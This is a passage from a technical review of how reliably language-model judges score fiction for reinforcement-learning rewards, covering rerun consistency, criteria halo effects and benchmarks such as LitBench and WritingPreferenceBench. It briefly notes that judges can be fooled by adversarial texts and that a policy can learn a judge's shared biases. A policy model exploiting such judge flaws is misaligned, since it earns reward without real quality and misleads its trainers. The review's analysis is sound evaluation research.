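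These results are harder to interpret for fiction. Tone is irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it is a large part of what makes a story good, so a judge that ignored it would be useless. The 35% does show how much a comparison can depend on manner alone, which is also the easiest thing for a policy to change. Marks, however, are easier than comparisons to manipulate with texts written deliberately to fool the judge, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work.

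Marks can also be more accurate than comparisons while using less text. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had judges pick the best of four answers, either by marking each one or by comparing all six pairs. On its measure of how well the judge found the best answer, GPT-4.1-mini scored 26% with marks and 12% with comparisons, and GPT-5 scored 80% and 69%, though on only 40 prompts. The comparisons used more than twice as much text. With only two answers to choose from, comparisons did better, and forcing the judge to choose revealed differences that its marks had hidden. Disjoint pairs also have the judge choose between two answers, but a group of eight still needs many such choices before the better stories reliably rank higher.

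## What repeated and varied runs of the judge show

The number of choices needed for a group of eight stories depends on how often the judge would make the same choice again. Researchers can measure this without human readers by giving the judge the same two texts twice, or by changing its instruction and counting the outcomes that change. They can also ask for a separate verdict on each criterion and check how often those verdicts differ. These tests can show whether the judge's verdicts are consistent and how much they depend on the criteria in the instruction, but not whether they are right.

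### The same question asked twice

Yorke's rerun study is the most detailed, but it covers chatbots, not fiction. It used the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, each answered every prompt once, and the prompts and answers stayed the same in every run. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders under the Arena-Hard instruction, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win for one model or a tie.

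Yorke ran this setup three times on one day with the temperature at zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero the model should always choose the most likely next word, although models that run on a company's servers still vary somewhat. On a scale where 50 means that the two models are level, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. These scores differ by at most 1.2 points, but on average 21.2% of pairs had a different outcome from one run to another.

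The total barely moves because the changes go both ways. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed for 105 pairs, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Most changes were only into or out of a tie, and just 2% of all pairs switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. The scoring rule causes a few of the changes because it counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. When Yorke counted such cases as ties, the share of changed outcomes fell from 21.2% to 19.3%.

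The judge's verdict changed most often when its preference was weak or absent. Yorke used the third run to sort the pairs by the strength of the judge's preference, and then compared the other two runs. The verdict changed for 43.4% of the pairs with no preference, 33.8% at the weakest preference, 17.6% at the next level, and about 5% at the two strongest. A policy's own texts tend to be close in quality, so a training run probably has more of these unstable pairs than a benchmark that compares two different models. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so the 21.2% is a better guide to training than to benchmarks in general.

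The judge's verdict can change between runs even when the right answer is clear, not only on questions of taste. One prompt set a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both programs by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed them all. In May, the judge had declared a decisive win for the failing program, but a repeat run in August reversed the verdict. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

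Applying these findings to fiction is inference. Stories have no test cases, so a judge may find more pairs too close to call and reverse its verdict more often. It may equally have consistent preferences in stories, such as for explained endings, and give the same verdict more reliably than it does on code.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who guess will agree on some pairs by luck, so a raw percentage makes agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

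κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two runs each give 40% of pairs to one model, 40% to the other and 20% to neither. If the outcomes were unrelated, the runs would still agree on 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of pairs. If they instead agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.67.

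Yorke used a weighted kappa on a five-level scale, where a disagreement costs more the further apart the two results are. By this measure, the unchanged runs of GPT-4.1 agreed with one another at 0.763 on average. Agreement between different judges was lower:

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.763 |
| GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.478 |
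| GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 |

The other rows should be compared with the first, because a second judge is unlikely to match GPT-4.1 much better than GPT-4.1 matches itself. The comparison is not fully controlled, since Claude and Gemini each ran only once, months before the main experiment and with different settings, and Gemini ran without internal reasoning. Even so, the gap is wide. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini moved the total score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, so two policies trained with these judges could get different rewards for more than a third of such pairs, even if the judges ranked whole models alike.

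### Changing the instruction

The main part of Yorke's experiment tested three changes to the instruction, each made or left out, in all eight combinations. The first change made factual and technical accuracy the main criterion and dropped the step where the judge writes its own answer. The second asked for only the verdict label, without reasoning. The third told the judge that the prompt came from a coding task. GPT-4.1 judged all 500 pairs at least twice under each combination.

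| Setup | Total score | Outcomes changed from the default | Outcomes changed on its own rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
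| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

The last column shows the change between the two setups minus their average rerun change, in percentage points. For accuracy first, that is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2, or about 6.7. So the new criteria changed some outcomes, but about three quarters of the difference would have appeared from rerunning the judge alone. This is a small effect, given that the new criteria shifted the judge's attention from several general qualities to one. The coding description had no clear effect on the coding prompts, where it was true, and a larger effect on the mathematics prompts, where it was false.

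Asking for the label alone had a much larger effect. The total fell by 4.1 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Of all the pairs, 31.4% became ties and only 4% switched winners. The missing reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the short instruction also left out the judge's own answer, the search for errors and the advice about ambiguous prompts.

A tie in these figures is any pair whose two verdicts average zero. That includes pairs where the judge had no preference and pairs where it contradicted itself by preferring whichever answer came first. The judge could repeat such a contradiction on every run, which may partly explain why only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun in the setups without reasoning.

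The most repeatable setup also differed most from the default. Repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose an instruction for training, because a judge can be repeatable and still call half of all pairs ties, and the policy learns nothing from those pairs. Across all 17 runs of the eight setups, only 131 of the 496 pairs with complete results had the same outcome every time.

### Why other studies find steadier judges

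In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reported much higher repeatability. They tested 21 judges from nine companies and had 17 of them repeat every verdict three to five times at temperature zero. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two runs. It averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs labelled with the correct answer. Eight judges passed 0.95 on MT-Bench and three on JudgeBench. GPT-4.1, the judge in Yorke's main experiment, scored 0.955 on MT-Bench and 0.891 on JudgeBench.

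These results are compatible with Yorke's 21.2%. An alpha of 0.955 does not mean that 4.5% of verdicts changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Norman and colleagues also compared single verdicts, while each of Yorke's outcomes combines two calls and changes if either call moves it across a boundary. If 5% of single verdicts changed independently, almost 10% of pairs would have at least one changed verdict. Yorke's judge also chose from five labels instead of three, and it compared two models picked for being close.

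The form of the judge's answer may matter most. The judges in the larger study gave short verdicts, and Norman and colleagues suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it. Yorke's judge wrote its own answer to the prompt and then a long comparison, where one different word early on can lead to a different argument. Without the reasoning, Yorke's figures drop to about the level in other rerun studies. Yorke cites one of these, by Ayyagari, who ran four judges ten times each and saw 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts change.

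A judge can pass a rerun test and still often be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest alpha on MT-Bench, at 0.992. But on JudgeBench its verdicts agreed with the correct labels at a kappa of only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges, and it had the strongest position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as repeatable on JudgeBench, with an alpha of 0.974, and its verdicts agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.875.

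### More votes and newer judges

An unsteady judge can be run several times and the majority verdict taken. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 68% of the time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether judges' errors are independent. They sampled repeated votes at a fairly high temperature, which should make the votes more varied, and estimated how strongly the errors were correlated.

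On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for those from MiniMax. A judge that got a pair wrong once usually got it wrong again. Extra votes therefore added little, and a forecast that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Correcting for the correlation reduced the median miss to 0.8 points. LLMBar is an extreme case because its pairs are designed to mislead judges, but the forecast that assumed independent errors also failed on PandaLM, a set of ordinary chatbot answers.

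Repeated marks show a similar pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges marked 2,377 student essays at least three times each, as far as the models remained available. One or two marks from the same judge gave a stable average, but averaging did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human rater.

The policy learns the judge's errors that recur across different stories, and rerunning the judge on the same pair can't identify those. For example, a judge might always misread one story about a ladder and prefer the duller version, and always misread a story about a train and prefer the livelier one. Rerunning the judge corrects neither error, but the two push the policy in opposite directions, and over thousands of prompts such errors largely cancel.

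A newer or larger judge isn't reliably more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a clear gain in accuracy, and only on two datasets. No MiniMax release differed reliably from the one before. No judge was best on every dataset, so a judge's good result on chatbot answers is weak evidence that it will judge stories well.

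Replacing the judge with a later version can still change the marks a great deal. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions, and in all five the later version was harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. One judge's provider also retired it halfway through the study. A change in harshness affects comparisons less because it applies to both texts and cancels out, but the new version may prefer different texts.

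### Whether the criteria are separate

The Arena-Hard instruction lists several qualities, but the judge gives one verdict. If the judge assesses each quality separately, the list can steer training. If it bases its assessment of every quality on a general impression, changing the list may have little effect. Two studies tested this by asking judges for an overall verdict and a verdict on each of five criteria.

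Their five criteria only partly match Arena-Hard's, which are helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and completeness. Both lists include completeness and conciseness. Their correctness criterion includes following the prompt's instructions, which Arena-Hard counts as helpfulness. Their style criterion combines creativity with a varied vocabulary and a friendly tone. Their list adds safety and has no separate criterion for relevance. The results therefore apply directly to completeness and conciseness, but only loosely to creativity.

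*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) uses factor analysis, a method for checking whether many measurements reflect a few underlying factors. If pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, while their spelling varies independently, two factors, roughly mathematical ability and spelling, can summarise the three marks. A loading is the correlation between a mark and a factor, and its square is the share of the mark's variation that the factor accounts for. Researchers compute the factors from the numbers alone and name them afterwards.

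They collected 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard and found three factors, which they called quality, accuracy and brevity. The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis and gives the correlation between each criterion and the overall score, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
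| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The quality factor accounts for 65% to 70% of the variation in each of correctness, completeness and style, but only 1% of the variation in conciseness. So the judge treats conciseness as separate but almost ignores it in the overall score. Correctness is somewhat independent because of the accuracy factor. Style is hardly independent at all, and it predicts the overall score almost perfectly.

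The instruction gives neither completeness nor conciseness priority, but in practice these judges favour completeness. This suggests that, of the two stories about the borrowed ladder, they would choose the one that explains everything. The evidence comes from chatbot answers, where omissions are more often real faults, so the preference could be weaker in fiction.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with four other judges and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. They also asked how well the five criterion verdicts predict the overall one. For this they fitted a formula in which the overall verdict is a weighted sum of the other five, along with a more flexible version that allows for curves and interactions. Even with the better formula, much of the variation in overall verdicts remained unexplained:

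| Judge | Variation not explained by the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The researchers read this as a failure to follow the instruction, which is fair for the worst cases but probably too strong for the rest. They had told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. A judge that gave correctness more weight on a mathematics problem than on a request for advice would be following that instruction, but a formula with one set of weights for all prompts would leave the difference unexplained. The program also recorded a tie when it couldn't find a verdict in the judge's text. This happened in 13% to 17% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-32B in the settings shown and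 in under 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini, so the low figure for GPT-4o-mini is more informative than the 90%. All four judges are now old, and they were small or cheap for their time.

Criteria can rank models almost identically without predicting single verdicts well, because the rankings are based on averages. When Feuer, Tseng and colleagues converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a ranking of models, the unexplained share fell from 26% to almost nothing. Averaging over 500 prompts removes whatever is particular to each one, as it did with Yorke's total score.

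### Real quality or a general impression

A stronger model may really write answers that are more correct, more complete and better phrased, so a high correlation between criteria doesn't prove that the judge confuses them.

This objection is serious for the correlations above 0.93, which appear to compare rankings of whole models. The models in that test ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Even a judge that assessed each criterion perfectly would put OPT-125m last on nearly all of them. The 2024 results on safety show how much such comparisons can inflate correlations. In GPT-4o's individual judgements, safety shared only 4% of its variation with the three factors, but across whole models it correlated at 0.73 with the overall score.

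The factor analysis is better evidence because it uses single judgements, but models of unequal strength wrote the answers there too. A stricter test takes one model's answers and changes one quality at a time. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues did this with their top-scoring model. They made one important fact in each answer false, and had GPT-4o-mini produce other versions that were repetitive, concise or sarcastic. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results. A false fact lowered the score by 13%, repetition by 8%, conciseness by 63% and sarcasm by 96%.

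If shared quality were the whole explanation, tone should not matter so much more than truth. But the changes were not equal in size, since the false fact was one statement in a long answer, while the sarcasm ran through all of it. The concise versions also lost some explanation along with the padding, so part of their penalty may be for incompleteness. The experiment shows what changes these judges' overall verdicts, but not whether they could distinguish the criteria if required to.

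Research on marking essays offers a more direct test. Examiners have long known of the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. To estimate it, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality, each criterion's difficulty and each judge's severity, and found that a judge's remaining errors on different criteria were still correlated. The effect fell by half when the judge marked each criterion in a separate call. The essays were the same in both cases, so their real quality can't explain the half that disappeared.

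Human raters also show a halo effect. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but a second check, in which both marked the same essays on the same scale, found no credible sign that the judges were worse. The objection is therefore partly right, because some of the correlation comes from the judge and some from the texts. The judge's share may be no larger than a human examiner's.

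In training, the texts in a group come from one policy and one prompt, so they differ much less in general quality than answers by OPT-125m and GPT-4. A larger part of any remaining correlation between criteria is therefore likely to come from the judge's halo effect. None of these studies measured this for texts by a single policy, though the experiment would be simple.

### The same test on stories

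There is little direct evidence on fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate 200 short stories for creativity and ten related qualities. Half the stories came from a Reddit forum and half from five language models. People's ratings of creativity correlated most closely with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The model's ratings of creativity correlated most closely with its ratings of elaboration, roughly how developed and detailed a story is, and not at all with surprise.

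So the judge tended to treat creativity as something close to completeness, although the qualities did not all merge here as they did on Arena-Hard. If the same holds for comparisons, asking the judge to reward creativity would favour the ladder story with more events and explanation, and would no longer counterbalance the search for missing information.

However, the marks are a weak basis for this. The judge gave every story by a language model 5 out of 5 for creativity, and the human-written stories averaged 4.9. With so little variation, a few stories can determine a correlation. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that novelty marks by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied similarly little, and that listing several aspects in the instruction did not separate the texts any better. A comparison at least forces the judge to look for a difference, though the difference it finds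 may again be elaboration.

### When each verdict is a reward

A benchmark score averages hundreds of verdicts, but in training each verdict can change the policy. Yorke suggests, but has not tested, that this makes preference data for training especially vulnerable to unstable verdicts. When two answers are both correct, labelling one as worse may teach the policy presentation instead of quality. This applies to nearly every pair of stories, since neither story is wrong.

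The judge's random inconsistency looks manageable. Only 2% of Yorke's pairs changed winner on a rerun, and a move between a win and a tie changes the reward half as much as a reversal does. Such noise weakens the reward without changing its direction. Close pairs will have more of it, but a wrong choice between them does the least harm.

Rerunning the judge on the same pair is a poor way to reduce the error that remains. If errors on repeated votes have a correlation of ρ, the average of k votes has an error variance of

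ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

relative to a single vote. With ρ at 0.95, five votes reduce the variance by only 4%. With ρ at 0.7, they reduce it by 24%. Five different pairs would usually be a better use of the same five calls, because the judge's misreading of one story need not carry over to the next. A second run is still worth having on a sample of pairs, since it measures how much noise the reward contains.

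A change that pushes many verdicts the same way is more worrying, and the total score doesn't reliably reveal it. On code and mathematics, Yorke tested whether changed outcomes were linked to the relative length or formatting of the answers, and found no link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That is reassuring about those two features, but no one has sorted changed verdicts on stories by whether the ending was open or explained, or by how ornate the prose was.

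Adding noise doesn't solve this either. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measured how far a judge's scores shift when, for example, an answer's formatting changes. They then moved all scores towards the centre and added random noise, so that such a shift is unlikely to exceed a set limit. This is useful for a published ranking, which should not look more certain than it is. It would do little for a GRPO reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the shrinking, and the noise averages out over many texts while the preference for a certain format remains.

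If one call produces one general impression, adding "creativity" to the list of criteria, or moving it to the top, may hardly change what the policy learns. In Yorke's accuracy-first setup, a complete change of priorities produced an excess of 6.7 points, which is consistent with this. Using a separate call for each criterion lets the researchers, rather than the judge, set the weights, and should reduce the halo. But it takes many more calls. Comparing all pairs in a group of eight in both orders takes 56 calls per prompt, and five criteria would raise that to 280.

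## Agreement between judges and human readers

Extra calls to the judge are worth making only if its verdicts match readers' preferences for the same stories. The usual measure is human agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the text that people preferred. A judge that picks at random scores 50%. Even an ideal judge would score below 100% against individual readers, because readers disagree with one another.

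### How far readers agree

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gathered 10,920 judgements from 28 writers trained on leading American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public. For each judgement, a reader compared an excerpt by a trained writer with one by a language model, without knowing which was which. Both excerpts imitated the same well-known author in up to 450 words. In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples alone. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on the author's complete works. The table shows agreement within each group of readers, measured by kappa.

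| Readers | AI excerpts | Kappa for style | Kappa for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | instructions only | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Trained writers | fine-tuned on the author | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| General readers | instructions only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| General readers | fine-tuned on the author | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Kappa gives a rough limit on how well any judge could do. Suppose that a share p of readers prefers the more popular text in each pair, and that the two possible answers are equally common overall. Kappa is then (2p − 1)². A judge that always picked the more popular text would agree with a single reader with probability

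p = (1 + √κ) / 2.

A kappa of 0.41 between readers limits a judge's agreement with individual readers to 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.67 gives a limit of 91%, and 0.08 gives 64%. The true limits are somewhat lower, because some pairs divide readers more than others. A judge that agreed with individual members of the public on 64% of pairs might therefore already capture all of their shared taste. A benchmark can raise the limit by collecting many readers' preferences for each pair and comparing the judge with the majority.

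A group can share a preference even when its members hardly agree on individual pairs. The general readers showed such low agreement, yet they chose the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of their quality verdicts, depending on the model, when the models worked from instructions alone. The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts in the same condition. A reward based on general readers' votes would be very noisy, but over thousands of pairs it would still push the policy towards writing that trained writers dislike. The two groups' preferences didn't conflict after the fine-tuning, when the estimated chance of preferring the AI excerpt for quality was 58% among trained writers and 70% among general readers.

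Expert and lay readers also give different reasons for their judgements. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the explanations of 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a text had moved them without explaining how. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and about how these served the meaning. The lay reasons resemble the Arena-Hard criteria of clarity and relevance, while the experts' reasons are closer to the criteria that researchers have written for fiction. The criteria given to a model judge may therefore affect which of these groups the resulting writing pleases.

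Earlier studies fit this pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six that compared AI texts with human ones. Ordinary readers favoured the AI texts in two, even though one of these studies used top writers for comparison. In two others, literary experts favoured the work of professional writers over AI texts. The remaining two, one assessed by writing students and one by a language model, found rough parity.

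People agree more when they know what each text was supposed to do. In *Evaluating Text Creativity across Diverse Domains*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three people rate the creativity of 400 pairs of texts without any context. The raters' intraclass correlation, which is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.59. It rose to 0.75 when both texts in a pair answered the same prompt. GRPO already compares texts written for the same prompt.

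### The Torrance-based test

*Art or Artifice?*, a 2024 paper by Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, was an early attempt to standardise expert judgement of fiction. It adapted four qualities from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, psychological tests published in 1966 in which people do tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip and their ideas are scored for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The paper's experts rated stories by professional writers above those by language models. Cao, Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that language models judge creativity unreliably.

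The test is now mainly of historical interest, since it used the models of its time and only 48 stories. Researchers still use the stories to check newer judges. Cao, Wang and colleagues, for example, drew 36 pairs from them by treating the human stories as the more creative ones. But with 36 pairs, the standard error of a judge's score is about 8 percentage points, so a judge that is right 60% of the time is hard to tell from one that is right 70%.

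### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

*LitBench* solved the problem of size by using votes that people had already cast. Its stories come from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users vote for the ones they like. The LitBench test set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 of these stories, which average 550 words. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Raw vote counts are misleading, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. Because earlier stories have more time to collect votes, they kept only pairs in which the later story won. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it won about half. A judge that simply prefers longer stories would then score about 50%.

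To check the filters, they trained small reward models on larger sets of pairs with some filters removed. Without the time rule, accuracy on the test set stopped improving at 65%. Without the length rule, it stopped at 70%, and the reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. More data did not make up for either bias, even though the set without the time and length rules had 395,000 pairs, about nine times the 43,827 in the filtered training set.

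| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained, verdict only | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Generative reward model, trained, reasons first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, untrained | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

"Untrained" means that the judge was not specifically trained on story preferences. The 2026 conference version of the paper has the same main figures as the 2025 preprint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet remains its best untrained judge. The gap between 73% and 78% is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error on 2,480 pairs is about 0.9 points. A small model trained on the right preferences can therefore beat a much larger model without that training.

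The trained models partly learned the taste of Reddit voters. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They also fitted a simple formula to features that a separate model had extracted from the texts. Stories were more likely to win if they had a character's detailed inner thoughts, witty or dark dialogue, or jokes about storytelling, and less likely if they had sustained first-person narration or long passages of world-building. These features predicted the winner in 61% of the test pairs, so votes reflect the writing to some extent. But a story like the one that ends with Ruth's hand on the ladder might do badly on the forum because it has no joke or twist.

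Some of the untrained judges' accuracy may also come from knowing the forum. The researchers tried six instructions, three of which asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes. One of these three advised it to look for "clever twists or satisfying conclusions". Predicting upvotes is a legitimate task, but it differs from deciding which story is better.

*LitBench*'s most important test for training used new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the paper's scalar reward model selected the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six people in Britain and the United States then judged these pairs, with 10 to 13 votes per pair. They chose the story the model had scored higher 56.4% of the time. *LitBench* treats this as confirmation that the model works on machine-written stories, but the result is weak. It is only slightly above the 50%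 expected by chance, even though the best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than two picked at random.

The same reward model also did poorly on other people's benchmarks. It picked the preferred text in 67% of pairs on a set of style imitations, 54% on a set of Arena votes, and between 47% and 50% on three others, including the 2024 Torrance-based data. Most of these sets contain edited drafts or machine-written text, whereas LitBench's training stories were all written by people. The model's 78% accuracy on one kind of story is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

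### Texts matched for correctness and length

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests judges on machine-written text. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 categories, from poems, fairy tales and scripts to advertisements and meeting minutes. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish.

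Two texts became a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not very different. These criteria were meant to leave only subjective quality for the judge to assess. But the length matching is loose, since in English the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

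Average agreement with human readers was 53.9% for fourteen untrained judges and 52.7% for four scalar reward models. Ying and colleagues describe both groups as no better than chance, but some individual models did better. The judge Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7%. The scalar model RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6%, which is more than eight standard errors above 50% on 1,200 pairs.

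The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 81.8%, for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. Only one of the three models tested, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached that score, and only in English.

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

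The average of these six figures is about 65%, which is still better than the other kinds of judge but far from 82%. The results for scalar models also probably contain an error. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B match to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the average, which would almost never happen with two different models. Leaving out one of the rows would raise the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.5%. An error here would matter more for the paper's claim that larger models do no better, since Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is the only large scalar model in the comparison.

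Ying and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy varies by genre, with one scalar model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Those percentages correspond to 2 and 9 correct pairs out of 11, and almost every score for Chinese poetry fits a set of that size. A single model's score on so few pairs is very weak evidence of its accuracy.

Averages over all 14 untrained judges are more informative:

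| Genre | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Poetry | 65% | 56% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% |

Chance would give about 50% agreement in every cell. On Chinese promotional writing, which includes speeches, advertisements and blog posts, all 14 judges agreed with the annotators less than 50% of the time. Judging by the percentages, this category has about 118 pairs, so the result is hard to explain as luck. The judges appear to share a preference that the annotators did not have, and a policy trained on the judges' verdicts would learn to write the kind of text the annotators rejected. The pattern is stronger on English scripts, where 13 of the 14 judges were below 50%, but that category has only about 23 pairs.

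Adding more judges would not correct an error that they share. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that language models often agree because they favour the same surface features, not because they all recognise quality. It also finds that giving judges the same list of criteria can raise their agreement artificially. These 14 judges could be almost unanimous about a Chinese advertisement and still disagree with most readers.

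### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The best untrained judge on LitBench agreed with human readers 73% of the time, while the average on WritingPreferenceBench was 54%. Part of the gap comes from comparing a best score with an average, but even the best English score on WritingPreferenceBench was 69%, and good judges such as Claude 4 Opus reached 61%.

Noise in the human labels can explain only a little of this. If each annotator sided with the majority of similar readers 82% of the time, the limit given above for trained writers, a majority of three would do so 91% of the time, which is still far above 54%. Removing faulty texts doesn't explain much either, because LitBench found that grammatical errors and incoherence were not usually why a story lost.

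The origin of the texts is a better explanation. People with very different abilities and ideas wrote the LitBench stories. The WritingPreferenceBench texts come from language models, whose stories tend to resemble one another, and annotators had to separate a creative text from one that was merely competent. Results from LitBench's reward model support this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 78% on human stories to 56% when people compared its best and worst choices among GPT stories, although the readers were also different. A training run resembles WritingPreferenceBench much more closely than LitBench, and its texts are probably even harder to judge because all the texts in a group come from one model.

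Results on the two benchmarks also seem to differ on whether reasoning helps a judge. On LitBench, a trained judge agreed with human readers 78% of the time, but only 72% when it wrote out its reasons first. On WritingPreferenceBench, the best model was one that reasons before choosing.

LitBench offers the fairer comparison because it trained both versions on the same pairs. The reasons used for training came from GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with Reddit's votes on only 70% of pairs. A judge trained on those reasons may also learn to reach GPT-4.1's conclusions, and the version that gave reasons scored 72%, close to GPT-4.1's own result. The experiment therefore shows that training on GPT-4.1's reasons lowered agreement, but it doesn't show that reasoning always does. With larger models, the version that gave reasons improved to 74%.

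On WritingPreferenceBench, all three generative reward models write out their reasoning, yet two of the same size are 25 points apart in English. Reasoning can't explain that gap, which more likely comes from the models they started from or from their training. Among the untrained judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, and the Chinese score is almost four standard errors below chance. A judge whose preferences differ from readers' will choose the wrong story more reliably if it reasons carefully.

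### Judges from 2026

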